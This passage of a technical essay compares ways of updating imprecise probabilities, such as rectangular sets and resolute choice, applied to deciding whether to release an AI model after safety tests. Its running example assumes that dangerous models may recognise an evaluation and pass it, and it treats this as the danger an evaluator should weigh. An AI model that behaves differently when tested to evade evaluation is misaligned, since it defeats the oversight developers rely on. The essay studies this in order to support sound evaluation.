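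With α = 1/2, a clean result leaves q between 0.7 and 1 and the probability of danger between 8.9 and 12.2 percent. A flag leaves q between 0.4 and 0.7 and the probability of danger between 14.3 and 25 percent. The test still dilates the probability of danger if α is below 1/3 and causes sure loss if α is above 2/3.

The upper probability stays at 12.2 or 25 percent for every α, because the best-fitting prior is also the most alarming one after each result. A developer that follows the maxmin rule would therefore make the same choices whatever α it used. The updating rule could change the decision in tests where the most alarming prior fits the result badly.

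### Choosing one rule before the data

Under all the rules so far, the q that gives the highest probability of danger can change with the result. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) reject this because the source of the data is fixed even when nobody knows how good it is. Their decision maker chooses in advance what probability to report after each possible record. An imagined opponent then chooses the quality of the source and cannot change it once the data arrive.

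The decision maker minimises the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the probability it reports and the one it would report if it knew the quality of the source. In the simplest case, two states are equally likely, and a signal points to the true one with a probability somewhere between 1/2 and 1. The best report after one signal is 3/4, halfway between the answers for a worthless signal and a perfect one. With more data from a source that is even slightly informative, the decision maker eventually learns the truth, but more slowly than if it knew the source's quality.

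Che and colleagues use regret because the maxmin rule would make the problem trivial. The opponent would choose a worthless source, and the decision maker would ignore the data, much as the developer's best plan is to ignore the two-result test.

They assume that signals never point the wrong way, which isn't true of the two-result test, but the same criterion still gives an answer there. If regret is the expected squared gap, the best reports are about 9 percent after a clean result and 14 percent after a flag, so the developer would release after a clean result and hold after a flag. However, someone with a single prior and an average q of about 0.72 would give the same reports. The method replaces the opinion about q with a choice of how to measure errors, and another measure could give different reports.

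### Updating only the priors that support the plan

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) make the plan part of the updating rule. They require that an option chosen before the evidence still be best afterwards, compared with options that would pay the same as it if the evidence had been different. Their rules select some of the priors so that this requirement holds, and apply Bayes' rule to those.

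Their example resembles the earlier bets on red, blue and yellow marbles. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black, between 30 and 50 are red, and the rest are yellow. A maxmin decision maker prefers to bet on black when yellow pays nothing, and on red when yellow also pays. Once they learn that the ball is not yellow, prior-by-prior updating puts the probability of black between 44 and 57 percent, so they bet on black in both cases. To keep both choices, they have to use only the priors that give black a probability of at least 50 percent after the update in the first case, and at most 50 percent in the second.

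A probability of exactly 50 percent would satisfy both conditions, but a probability that satisfies both doesn't always exist. Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option, which pays 19/36 of the prize on either black or red. The decision maker's original choices remain best before the draw. For the decision maker to stick to them afterwards, the probability of black must be at least 53 percent in the first case and at most 47 percent in the second. The updated beliefs must therefore depend on the decision as well as the evidence.

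In the two-result test, the developer plans to release the model whatever the result. A rule of this family therefore drops the values of q that make release a mistake, those above 0.9 after a clean result and those below 0.775 after a flag. If it keeps all other values, the probability of danger ranges from 5.3 to 11.1 percent after a clean result and from 0 to 11.1 percent after a flag. Both ranges still extend above and below 10 percent, so the test dilates the probability of danger, but their upper ends are exactly at the tolerance limit, so the developer releases the model as planned.

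In later work, *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) makes the approach easier to use by supplying algorithms for it, and *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends it to other models of choice under ambiguity, including those based on regret.

### Carrying forward the branch that did not occur

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI alignment research, protects plans without dropping any priors. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out its foundations in 2020. They wanted a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses cannot include a full description of the world, since the world contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complex. An infra-Bayesian agent also follows a worst-case rule.

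Its update works on more than probabilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. It values an option with payoff f at λE_μ[f] + b. When a result occurs, the update is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)),

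where L is 1 if that result occurs and 0 otherwise, and g is the payoff of the agent's plan. The first part keeps each member's probabilities for the observed branch. The second adds to the offset whatever that member expected the plan to earn on the other branch. A final step rescales the values without changing the order of the options.

Suppose the developer starts with λ = 1 and b = 0 and sees a clean result. The offset becomes the expected payoff of releasing flagged models, 0.8q − 0.62. Releasing adds 0.72 − 0.8q, so the total is 0.1 for every q. Holding adds nothing, so its total has a worst case of −0.30, at q = 0.4. After a flag, releasing again has a total of 0.1, while holding has a worst case of −0.08, so the developer releases the model after either result. These values are the worst cases of the whole plans that the developer compared before the test, so the update in effect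 repeats the original comparison.

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the same test. The last column uses the 11.1 percent tolerance limit, except in the infra-Bayesian row, where the developer compares total values.

| Updating rule | Danger after a clean result | Danger after a flag | Choice after clean / after flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior by prior | 5.3–12.2% | 0–25% | Hold / hold |
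| Maximum likelihood, and Dempster's rule | 12.2% | 25% | Hold / hold |
| Geometric rule | 5.3% | 0% | Release / release |
| Relative maximum likelihood, α = 1/2 | 8.9–12.2% | 14.3–25% | Hold / hold |
| Least regret, chosen in advance | about 9% | about 14% | Release / hold |
| Plan-protecting rule of Hanany and Klibanoff | 5.3–11.1% | 0–11.1% | Release / release |
| Infra-Bayesian | 5.3–12.2%, with offsets | 0–25%, with offsets | Release / release |

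Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. When given a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. They also tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. The agent chose the better-paying policy at every level of predictor accuracy.

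The most relevant test has two arms, one giving a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In a "risky" world, the agent sometimes loses 1,000 when it pulls the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4 percent, the same as for a Bayesian agent that knew the 99 percent figure. A Bayesian agent that wrongly put the figure at 1 percent had a catastrophe rate of 65 percent.

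Caution lowered the agent's reward when only 1 percent of worlds really were risky. The cautious agent's median regret, the reward it lost compared with an agent that knew the true world, was 39.6, against 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent that chose greedily. The experiments are small and compare the cautious agent only with Bayesian agents. None compares the infra-Bayesian update with prior-by-prior updating under the same worst-case rule, so they are better evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of caution than about whether carrying the other branch forward helps.

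### Whether these rules ignore a danger

After a clean result, the plan-protecting rule discards values of q above 0.9. At those values, dangerous models nearly always recognise the test and pass it, which is what an evaluator should worry about. These high values also made the clean result most likely. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only q = 1, which the plan-protecting rule discards.

The ceiling of 11.1 percent comes from the payoffs, not the test results. A second developer with the same evidence might value the release of a dangerous model at −10. It would plan to hold, and the full set of priors supports that plan, so it could keep all the priors and report upper probabilities of 12.2 and 25 percent. The two developers would then publish different risks for the same model because one assigned a larger loss to releasing a dangerous model.

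A defender can answer that the smaller set is used only to make the decision, and that the evaluator can still publish the full range. The developer also considered q = 1 when it chose the plan. If that is the true value, releasing clean models contributes −0.08 to the plan, but releasing flagged models contributes 0.18, because they are all safe. The developer weighed both figures together, so counting only the first after a clean result would mean judging half of a plan that it had chosen as a whole.

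Hanany and Klibanoff, following the economist Mark Machina, argue that someone who guards against the worst case does not value a plan one branch at a time, so there is no reason to expect that person's later preferences to ignore the branch that didn't occur. Consequentialists reply that after a clean result, the gain of 0.18 from flagged models can no longer occur.

The defence is more convincing for a developer that tests many models, if q is the same for all of them. Both results will then occur, and always releasing earns an average of 0.1 per model whatever q is. For a single model that might cause irreversible harm, the result that did not occur is hypothetical, and the case for counting it depends on the value of sticking to plans.

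Considering options that are no longer available can help someone keep to a plan. Halpern and Leung describe a student who plans to start studying for an exam tomorrow, then puts it off again the next day. They show that she won't procrastinate if she measures her regret against the options she has already given up as well as those still open. More generally, they prove that someone who minimises regret this way never reverses a plan as long as they learn nothing new. When new information arrives, counting the forgone options is still necessary to prevent reversals but no longer sufficient.

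However, an updating rule that protects a plan doesn't improve the plan. If a developer finds it unacceptable to release a flagged model, it disagrees with the plan that the maxmin rule selects before the test, and changing the updating rule won't fix that.

### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested some of these predictions with small bets. Several experiments, including one by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), test whether people obey dynamic consistency and consequentialism. *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) tests dilation itself.

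Their subjects could win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then told them which colour had come up, but the message might be false. Whether it was true depended on a chip drawn from a bag of 100 chips in an undisclosed mix of two colours. The experimenters asked each subject what sure amount would be as good as the bet, with and without a message. They measured attitudes to ambiguity separately, by comparing the values of bets on urns with known and unknown contents.

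If the message could be true with any probability from 20 to 80 percent, prior-by-prior updating widens the chance of winning from exactly 50 percent to that same range. The worst-case expected payoff then falls from $10 to $4 after either message. Subjects who dislike ambiguity should therefore value the bet less after receiving a message, and pay to avoid receiving one. Maximum likelihood updating makes the same prediction because every prior gives each message a probability of 1/2, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two rules.

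Most subjects disliked ambiguity or were neutral towards it, and the median change in their valuations was zero. Those who disliked ambiguity typically put no value, positive or negative, on the message, and a stronger dislike did not reliably go with a larger change in valuation. Subjects who liked ambiguity raised their valuations substantially, as the theory predicts.

Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that the first group may have been following a different rule. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule would fit, because a subject who planned to bet regardless of the message would value the bet as before. The approach behind proxy updating, which the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer designed so that the possible messages could not all be bad news, would also fit. Or the subjects may update prior by prior when they have to but choose not to process a message that could only make them worse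 off. A subject who thought the message equally likely to be true or false, or who paid no attention to it, would also leave the value unchanged.

Other experiments do find that people react to unclear evidence. In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Epstein and Halevy (2023) found that people departed further from Bayes' rule when signals were always informative but to an unknown degree than when their accuracy was known. Yucheng Liang found that people react too weakly to information of uncertain accuracy, especially when the news is good. According to Cheng, the relative maximum likelihood rule can describe behaviour like that Liang observed if α differs between results. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) also studied messages of unclear reliability in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*. In an earlier version of their experiment, people's reactions depended on their attitude to ambiguity.

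These findings are useful for predicting how people will respond to an ambiguous test report, and they count against models that assume everyone updates prior by prior, but they don't settle which rule is right. People often misapply Bayes' rule even when they know exactly how accurate a signal is, and few would conclude from this that the rule is mistaken. A subject who ignores a puzzling message about a $20 bet also has much less at stake than a developer deciding whether a clean result means that a model is safe or that it recognised the test.

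## The view that the set of priors should be built to keep plans stable

A developer can keep both prior-by-prior updating and the maxmin rule if it changes the set of priors instead. Economists who favour this approach build the set so that the developer's plan already accounts for the worst case it will consider after each test result. The developer then has no reason to abandon the plan, but it may have to start with a wider range of probabilities than it believes.

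### Rectangular sets

A prior for a test has two parts, the chances of the results and the beliefs that follow each result. In a rectangular set, every admissible version of one part can be combined with every admissible version of the other. To build such a combination, take the chances of the results from one member P₀ and the beliefs after each result E_i from any member P_i:

Q = Σ P₀(E_i) × P_i(· | E_i).

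The set is rectangular if it contains every Q of this kind. If it doesn't, adding them all gives the smallest rectangular set that contains the original.

The added priors can include judgments found in none of the original priors. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, two experts agree that a test's two results are equally likely and that the test is uninformative about some event. One gives the event a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. Combining the first expert's probability for the event after one result with the second expert's after the other produces a prior under which the test is informative, which neither expert believes.

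*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes each added prior as a new expert with a veto. The new expert agrees with some existing expert about the chances of the test results and, once a result is known, with some existing expert about everything else. Making the set of priors rectangular therefore leaves the ranges after the test unchanged and can widen only the ranges before it.

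### Why rectangular sets keep plans stable

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2003) proves the main theorem, that maxmin preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set of priors is rectangular and the decision maker updates it prior by prior. Dynamic consistency here applies to every pair of options, not only to the best plan. If one option is at least as good as another after every possible test result, it must also be at least as good before the test.

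The reason a rectangular set is enough can be seen in a tree with two stages, where a test result comes first and the outcome of the decision second. With other sets, an option's worst case before the test can be better than the average of its worst cases after the results. In a rectangular set the two are equal, because the prior that combines the worst chances of the results with the worst case after each one is itself a member:

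min over P of Σ P(E) × E_P[u(a) | E] = min over P of Σ P(E) × min over Q of E_Q[u(a) | E].

The developer can therefore work backwards, finding the best choice after each result. Together, these choices form a best plan, because improving one branch can never make the whole plan worse.

The two-result test shows what goes wrong when the set of priors is not rectangular. The chance of danger is exactly 10 percent, but the chance q that a dangerous model tests clean is unknown. With the earlier payoffs, the worst case of release is about −0.10 after a clean result and −1.25 after a flag. Suppose the developer could instead take a fixed charge exactly equal to the worst case for whichever result occurs. It would be indifferent between the charge and release after either result, so dynamic consistency requires it to be indifferent before the test. But before the test it prefers release, which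 is worth 0.1, to the charge, which is worth −0.37 in the worst case. Such a pair of options exists whenever a closed and convex set lacks one of the combined priors.

This also explains why Grünwald and Halpern could find sets that aren't rectangular but never cause reversals. They ask only whether the best plan stays best, not whether every comparison stays consistent. Their theorem adds a condition, because if some priors in a rectangular set give a result zero probability and others don't, a plan can be among the best before the test and a mistake after that result.

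*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) extends the idea of a rectangular set to decision rules other than maxmin.

### The two-result test made rectangular

The parts available for combination are the ends of three ranges.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result | 76% (q = 0.4) | 82% (q = 1) |
| Danger after a clean result | 5.3% (q = 0.4) | 12.2% (q = 1) |
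| Danger after a flag | 0% (q = 1) | 25% (q = 0.4) |

Any value from one row can now be combined with any value from the others. The probability of danger before the test was exactly 10 percent, but it now ranges from 4 percent (0.76 × 0.053 + 0.24 × 0) to 15.3 percent (0.76 × 0.122 + 0.24 × 0.25).

The tolerance limit is 11.1 percent, so the developer would no longer release the model untested. Releasing regardless of the result now has a worst case of −0.37. Releasing only after a clean result still has a worst case of −0.08, and releasing only after a flag still has a worst case of −0.30, so the best plan is never to release. After either result the developer still prefers to hold, as it did before the set was enlarged, so no reversal occurs.

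The developer gives up an estimate it had treated as exact. Under the prior that yields 15.3 percent, safe models test clean about 79 percent of the time, but everyone had agreed on 80 percent, as well as on a 10 percent chance of danger. No value of q produces this prior. Becoming consistent also earns the developer no money. Always releasing earns 0.1 under every value of q, and a developer with the rectangular set gives up that 0.1 from the start instead of after the result.

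Enlarging the set doesn't always widen the range for danger. In the first section's example, the starting range was 2 to 8 percent and everyone agreed on the test's error rates. The member that starts at 8 percent assigns the highest probability to a flag and to danger after either result, so combining its probabilities with those of other members can't raise the probability of danger above 8 percent. By the same reasoning, it can't fall below 2 percent.

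The range does widen when the test itself is in doubt, even if the plan would not reverse. If q lies between 40 and 70 percent, the original developer plans to release only after a clean result and keeps to that plan. Making the set rectangular does not change the plan, but it replaces the exact 10 percent with a range of 7.2 to 12.7 percent.

### The defence of the wider set

Epstein and Schneider reply that there are two sets, one containing the probability laws that a decision maker thinks possible and another that it uses to choose, which also reflects its reasoning about its own later choices. On this reading, 15.3 percent isn't an estimate of how often models are dangerous. The developer can still believe in 10 percent while planning with the wider range, because it knows that it will judge each result by the worst case for that result. It can't count on a plan to release a model that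 it will end up holding anyway.

They find the approach most natural when each step brings new uncertainty. Their example is a quantity that moves up or down by one in each period, where the chance of an upward move is known only to lie in some interval. If the chance in one period is unrelated to the chance in the next, every combination of chances is possible, so the set of priors is rectangular from the start. An evaluator would be in this position if a model's ability to recognise tests could change unpredictably from one round to the next.

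But if q is fixed, the same value has to account for every result. Grünwald and Halpern connect this to the bookie who picks a distribution from the set. A bookie who must pick from the rectangular set before the test leaves the developer as poorly informed as one who picks from the original set after seeing the result. Making the set rectangular therefore amounts to planning against a bookie who can wait for the result. A developer that believes q is fixed may reasonably refuse to do so.

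### Combinations nobody believes

The refusal can be very valuable, as another of Grünwald and Halpern's examples shows with numbers added. Two experts disagree about which of two signals will appear, and each is 99 percent sure of their own prediction. Each thinks a certain event is 99 percent likely if the signal they expect appears and 1 percent likely if the other does. Both experts therefore expect someone who always predicts the event to be right about 98 percent of the time.

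The rectangular set contains a prior that combines the first expert's probabilities for the signals with the second expert's beliefs after the expected signal. Under such a prior, the event has a 1 percent probability, whichever signal appears. A decision maker who follows the worst-case rule then predicts by tossing a fair coin, which is right half the time. The decision maker gives up a nearly certain prediction that both experts endorsed to guard against a prior that neither holds.

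Epstein and Schneider acknowledge a similar problem with the urn of 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. In their version, between 15 and 45 of the 60 are blue. A person who dislikes ambiguity prefers to bet on "blue or yellow", which has a known chance of about 67 percent, over "red or yellow", whose chance may be as low as 50 percent. If the person will first learn whether the marble is yellow, making the set of priors rectangular turns the known chance of red, about 33 percent, into a range of about 20 to 56 percent. The worst case for "blue or yellow" then falls to about 44 percent, while the worst case for "red or yellow" stays at 50 percent, so the person now prefers "red or yellow".

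*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* accepts such a change as reflecting the ambiguity that the news will bring. It quotes the opposite view, held by the economists Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, that dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect. The paper calls its approach complementary to theirs. It also notes that relying on a single expert would prevent reversals, but that there seems to be no objective procedure for choosing the best one.

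### Dependence on the order of tests

Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. If the person with the urn will first learn whether the marble is red, the original set is already rectangular and the chance of red stays at exactly 1/3. The same knowledge of the urn therefore yields different ranges for the chance of red, depending on which announcement comes first.

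The order of evaluations matters in the same way. Suppose the developer plans to run both the two-result test and the test from the first section, which flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. The two tests' results are independent given whether the model is dangerous. Before any testing, the rectangular set puts the probability of danger between 4 and 15.3 percent if the two-result test comes first, and between 4 and 13.4 percent if it comes second. A developer with a tolerance limit of 14 percent would therefore find an untested release acceptable only if the two-result test were scheduled second, although it knows the same things about the model under either schedule.

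This dependence also means that the developer may again refuse free evidence. Once the set is rectangular, a free test can't lower the value of the best plan, because the developer can carry out whichever plan it prefers, including one that ignores the result. But the developer may choose its set only after deciding whether to test. If no test is scheduled, it has no reason to widen the exact 10 percent, and release is worth 0.1, whereas its best plan is worth 0 if the two-result test is scheduled. The developer would therefore still pay to have the test cancelled. The approach avoids this only if the developer adopts the wider range whether or not the test takes place, which is hard to justify if the test is the reason for widening it.

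### Deciding when to stop testing

Rectangular sets make it easier for a developer to decide when to stop costly testing. In each round, the developer compares the value it can guarantee by stopping now with the worst-case expected value of one more round, minus the cost of that round. Because the set is rectangular, the developer can solve the last round first and work backward, without checking each later choice against an earlier plan.

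*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2019) uses this method to obtain exact solutions for a decision maker who pays to watch a noisy signal in continuous time. In one application, she can bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls or on a second urn that is either 62.5 or 37.5 percent red, without knowing which. The signal drifts towards whichever colour is more common in the second urn. With a prize of 1 and a sampling cost of 0.01 per unit of time, her behaviour depends sharply on the width of her range of probabilities that red is more common. If the range is 48 to 52 percent, she samples until the evidence is strong enough and then bets on the second urn. If it is 47.5 to 52.5 percent, she bets on the first urn without sampling.

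The refusal comes from the combined priors. When the evidence so far favours one colour, red or blue, the worst case for learning uses the prior most favourable to the other colour to predict the next signal. She therefore plans as if new signals will tend to cancel old ones. A wider range first makes her sample for longer, because only a long record could change her bet, but beyond a cutoff sampling is no longer worth its cost.

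Their other application is a test between two hypotheses. If everyone who holds a single prior from the set would stop and accept the same hypothesis, the cautious decision maker should do so too. But when the two possible errors are equally bad, it may be best for her to stop even if all of those people would keep sampling. An evaluator who recalculates the value of more testing under each prior separately can therefore find that another round is worthwhile under every prior, even though the maxmin rule, applied to the rectangular set, rejects it. Whether this counts against the evaluator or against the rectangular set depends on whether the combined priors should be given any weight.

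Epstein and Ji defend dynamic consistency as a guide for someone who can list the possible results in advance. They add that a decision maker can and should reconsider after a surprise. Testing a frontier model can produce such surprises, for instance a kind of behaviour that nobody had thought to include in the plan. The evaluator may then want an entirely new range.

### Ranges rebuilt after each round

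An organisation may also routinely build a new range each round by updating its best estimate and drawing a new margin of uncertainty around it, instead of updating each member of the old set. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026, preprint) shows that this can reverse a plan even when every calculation follows Bayes' rule.

In Yanç's example, a state is either high or low. The best estimate for "high" is 0.5, with a range of 0.3 to 0.7. A signal that is right 80 percent of the time then points to "high". Prior-by-prior updating gives an inherited range:

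lower end: 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.632

upper end: 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56/0.62 ≈ 0.903.

The best estimate moves to 0.8, and the organisation sets a new range of 0.7 to 0.9 around it. A risky option is worth 1 if the state is high and −1 if it is low, so its expected value is 2p − 1 when "high" has probability p. A safe option is worth 0.3.

| Range used after the signal | Worst-case value of the risky option | Choice |
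|---|---|---|
| Inherited, 0.632 to 0.903 | 0.263 | Safe (0.3) |
| Rebuilt, 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 | Risky |

The organisation had planned to take the safe option after this signal, but it takes the risky one. Nobody doubts the signal's accuracy, so the organisation would have kept to its plan with the inherited range. If "high" means that a model is safe to release, the rebuilt range has lowered the upper probability of danger from 36.8 to 30 percent, which is below the 35 percent tolerance limit implied by these payoffs.

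A rectangular set doesn't prevent this reversal, because it only makes choices based on that set consistent with each other, and the organisation has replaced it with another. Yanç proves that choices are consistent for all payoffs only if two conditions hold. Each set must be rectangular, or at least give the same worst-case values as its rectangular version, and the rebuilt sets must agree with the inherited ones.

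Yanç measures the price of relearning as the loss from the new choice, judged by the old range. Here it is 0.3 − 0.263, or about 0.037. This loss doesn't imply that the old range was better, and someone who trusts the new range will regard the switch as an improvement. If the safe option had a value of 0.2 or 0.45, there would be no loss, because both ranges would lead to the same choice.

Rebuilding can also make an organisation more cautious. When an estimate follows a bell curve, the inherited margin shrinks in proportion to the variance, while a margin rebuilt at a fixed level of confidence shrinks only in proportion to the standard deviation. Using supermarket data on three brands of orange juice, Yanç calculates that the rebuilt margins would be 1.6 to 2.2 times as wide as the inherited ones.

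### Why a shrinking range breaks with the old one

The conflict is easiest to see in log-odds, where evidence whose accuracy is agreed shifts a range without changing its width. The range of 0.3 to 0.7 has a width of 1.69 in log-odds, and the inherited range has the same width after the signal, but the rebuilt range has a width of 1.35. A rule for building ranges has to keep the same shape around the best estimate in every round to match the results of updating. A rule that narrows the range as data accumulate must therefore at some point give a different range from the one that updating the earlier range would give.

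Under Yanç's general theorem, if a range contains more than one probability and each rebuilt range equals the updated version of the one before, the whole range can't close in on a single probability strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that small changes in the best estimate cause only small changes in the range, that evidence can be arbitrarily weak, and that possible pieces of evidence can combine to move beliefs in any direction. The assumption about weak evidence can fail for a fixed test with a few possible results, each of which shifts beliefs substantially.

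The restriction to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 matters for AI evaluations because a particular model either is dangerous or isn't, and tests with known error rates can push an inherited range towards 0 or 100 percent. The range then becomes very narrow in percentage points, but its width in log-odds stays the same. The theorem applies when evaluators go from "5 to 20 percent" to "9 to 11 percent" as they learn more, because evidence whose accuracy is agreed on could not have moved every member of the earlier set into the later range.

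Commissioning new expert estimates after each round rebuilds the range in this sense. Take the first section's panel, whose range of 2 to 8 percent falls to 0.5 to 1.9 percent after a clean result. Suppose the developer instead tells a new panel about the clean result and receives a range of 1 to 12 percent. With a tolerance limit of 10 percent, the developer now withholds a model that it had planned to release. The clean result can't explain the new range, because with agreed error rates it would have left the upper odds of danger about 4.3 times the lower odds, and the new upper odds are 13.5 times the new lower odds.

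The new panel may know something that the old one didn't, it may distrust the test, or it may simply have different members. The developer can tell these explanations apart by asking the old panel to update as well, and by asking the new panel what range it would have given without the test result. The developer has good reason to abandon its plan if the new panel has learned that models of this kind recognise the test, but a much weaker reason if only the membership has changed.

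As a repair, Yanç also proposes choosing one shape for the range in log-odds and re-centring it after each round. Giving equal weight to the shapes of the first and the rebuilt range in the example gives a compromise range that starts at 0.33 to 0.70 and updates to 0.67 to 0.90. The risky option is then worth 0.33 after the signal, so the organisation plans to take it and does. But the organisation has to choose the shape before the evidence arrives and can't narrow it later, however much the experts come to agree.

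## The views that plans should be fixed in advance or made around later reversals

A developer can handle plan reversal without changing its set of priors or its updating rule. It can commit to the plan that was best at the start and carry it out even if it later prefers another plan. Or it can predict which plans it would later abandon and choose the best of the others, which economists call consistent planning. The two approaches lead to different choices in an example with several rounds of testing, although none of the tests causes dilation.

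### Three clean rounds or four

Suppose a model has a 30 to 70 percent chance of being dangerous. Each evaluation round independently flags a dangerous model half the time and never flags a safe one, so a flag proves danger and the developer shelves the model. Each round adds a loss of 1, releasing a dangerous model adds 10, and shelving a safe one adds 5. A correct final decision adds no loss. The developer wants the lowest worst-case expected loss and does not randomize its choices.

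If the developer plans to release after n clean rounds, the loss is n for a safe model and, on average, 2 + 8/2ⁿ for a dangerous one. That average includes the rounds before the dangerous model is caught and the risk of never catching it.

| Plan | Cost if safe | Expected cost if dangerous | Expected cost at 30% danger | Expected cost at 70% danger | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0 | 10 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
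| Release after 1 clean round | 1 | 6 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Release after 2 clean rounds | 2 | 4 | 2.60 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| Release after 3 clean rounds | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Release after 4 clean rounds | 4 | 2.5 | 3.55 | 2.95 | 3.55 |
| Shelve at once | 5 | 0 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 3.50 |

The best plan is to release the model after three clean rounds, but those rounds leave the probability of danger between 5.1 and 22.6 percent. Releasing the model then has a worst-case expected loss of 2.26. Running a fourth round and releasing after a clean result lowers this to 1 + 5 × 0.226, or 2.13, so the developer runs the fourth round. If that round is also clean, the upper probability falls to 12.7 percent and the developer releases the model.

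The reversal happens because the worst case moves from the bottom of the range to the top. Before testing, the four-round plan looks worst at 30 percent, because the model is then probably safe and most of the testing is wasted. After three clean rounds, the developer has already paid for them. Releasing now and testing once more both look worst at the top of the range, where a fourth round is worth its cost.

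Everyone in this example agrees on the test's error rates. An earlier section showed that such agreement prevents reversals if no option is worth more when the model is dangerous than when it is safe. Here, however, shelving is worth more when the model is dangerous. Suppose the developer instead scored shelving as 0 and releasing a safe model as a gain of 5. Every plan in the table that could release the model would then have its worst case at 70 percent. The developer would shelve the model at once and have no plan to reverse.

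### Keeping to the first plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen used the term "resolute choice" for the policy of carrying out one's original plan. A resolute developer releases the model after three clean rounds because that was its plan, even if no contract or regulator requires it to. Unlike the updating rules that protect plans, resolute choice does not change the updated range. The developer releases the model even though it accepts that the probability of danger may be 22.6 percent and that a fourth round now looks better.

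One argument for fixing the plan in advance is that it gives the developer a better guarantee. Judged from the start, the worst-case expected cost is 3.00 if the developer keeps to the plan and 3.55 if it drifts into a fourth round.

Another argument, from the economist Mark Machina in 1989, is that people whose preferences depart from expected utility theory need not ignore the risks they have already borne. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets it. After the toss she gives the treat to the winner, because the other child has already had a fair chance. If she considered only what was still possible, she would prefer another toss to giving the winner the treat, and would never stop tossing.

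The developer's plan also balanced the risk of testing a safe model for too long against the risk of releasing a dangerous one. After three clean rounds, a developer who considers only future consequences gives no weight to the time and resources already spent on those rounds.

The weakness of resolute choice is that it can lead developers with the same range and options to act differently. If a second developer starts with a range of 5.1 to 22.6 percent and faces the same costs, its best plan is to run one round and release the model if the result is clean. The resolute developer now has the same range but releases its model without a fourth round, which would halve the remaining risk of releasing a dangerous model. People whom the model might harm could fairly ask why they should get less protection because the developer had already spent money on testing.

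### Judging a rule before or after the data

Statisticians who guard against the worst case can similarly settle on a complete decision rule in advance or choose an action once they have the data. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, asks when the second approach is justified.

In Lim's example, an analyst must decide whether to approve a policy. Its effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. Its effect in the target population is within 1 of that figure, and the analyst is also sure that this effect is zero on average. Suppose the study's result indicates the right figure 80 percent of the time. The expected effect in the target population is then between −1.8 and −0.6 after a bad result, and between 0.6 and 1.8 after a good one.

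Now compare always approving the policy with always rejecting it. In advance, both are worth exactly zero. The after-data method gives approval a worst case of −1.8 after a bad result and 0.6 after a good one, for an average of −0.6, so rejection looks better. This average comes from combining one prior's belief after the bad result with another's after the good result. The combination violates the analyst's own conviction that the average effect is zero. (If the analyst may also let the choice depend on the result, both methods recommend approving the policy only after a good one.)

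Lim shows that the after-data method is equivalent to planning in advance with the rectangular version of the original set. The main theorem is that, when every prior gives the data the same probabilities, the after-data method adds no new opinions about the quantity of interest if and only if the set has what Lim calls partially identified ambiguity. In such a set, the data can distinguish between groups of possibilities but not between the possibilities within a group. The analyst has one probability for each group and can combine any admissible belief about one group with any admissible belief about another.

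A test of a model's abilities could meet this condition. Suppose half of all models have a certain ability and the test detects it perfectly. Models with the ability have a 10 to 40 percent chance of being dangerous, and those without it have a 0 to 4 percent chance. Any figure from one range can be combined with any figure from the other. The overall range before the test is then 5 to 22 percent, where 5 is the average of the two low ends and 22 is the average of the two high ends.

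The condition fails if the evaluator also knows that exactly 12 percent of all models are dangerous. The chance of danger must then be 20 to 24 percent for models with the ability and 0 to 4 percent for the others. The upper ends of these ranges average 14 percent, so an evaluator who uses the after-data method is in effect planning for a risk they have ruled out.

Lim treats the advance method as the benchmark and concludes that analysts should use the after-data method only under partially identified ambiguity. Under that condition, a more informative test is always worth at least as much as a less informative one, so nobody has a reason to refuse free evidence.

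The theorem does not cover the repeated-rounds example, because the probability that the first round is clean ranges from 65 to 85 percent across the priors, and it does not cover the two-result test for the same reason. In that test, the after-data method still adds opinions, because the rectangular version of the set no longer keeps the chance of danger at exactly 10 percent. Lim's argument is a reason to judge plans in advance, but it does not explain why a developer should still follow its earlier judgment after seeing three clean rounds.

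### Planning around the later choice

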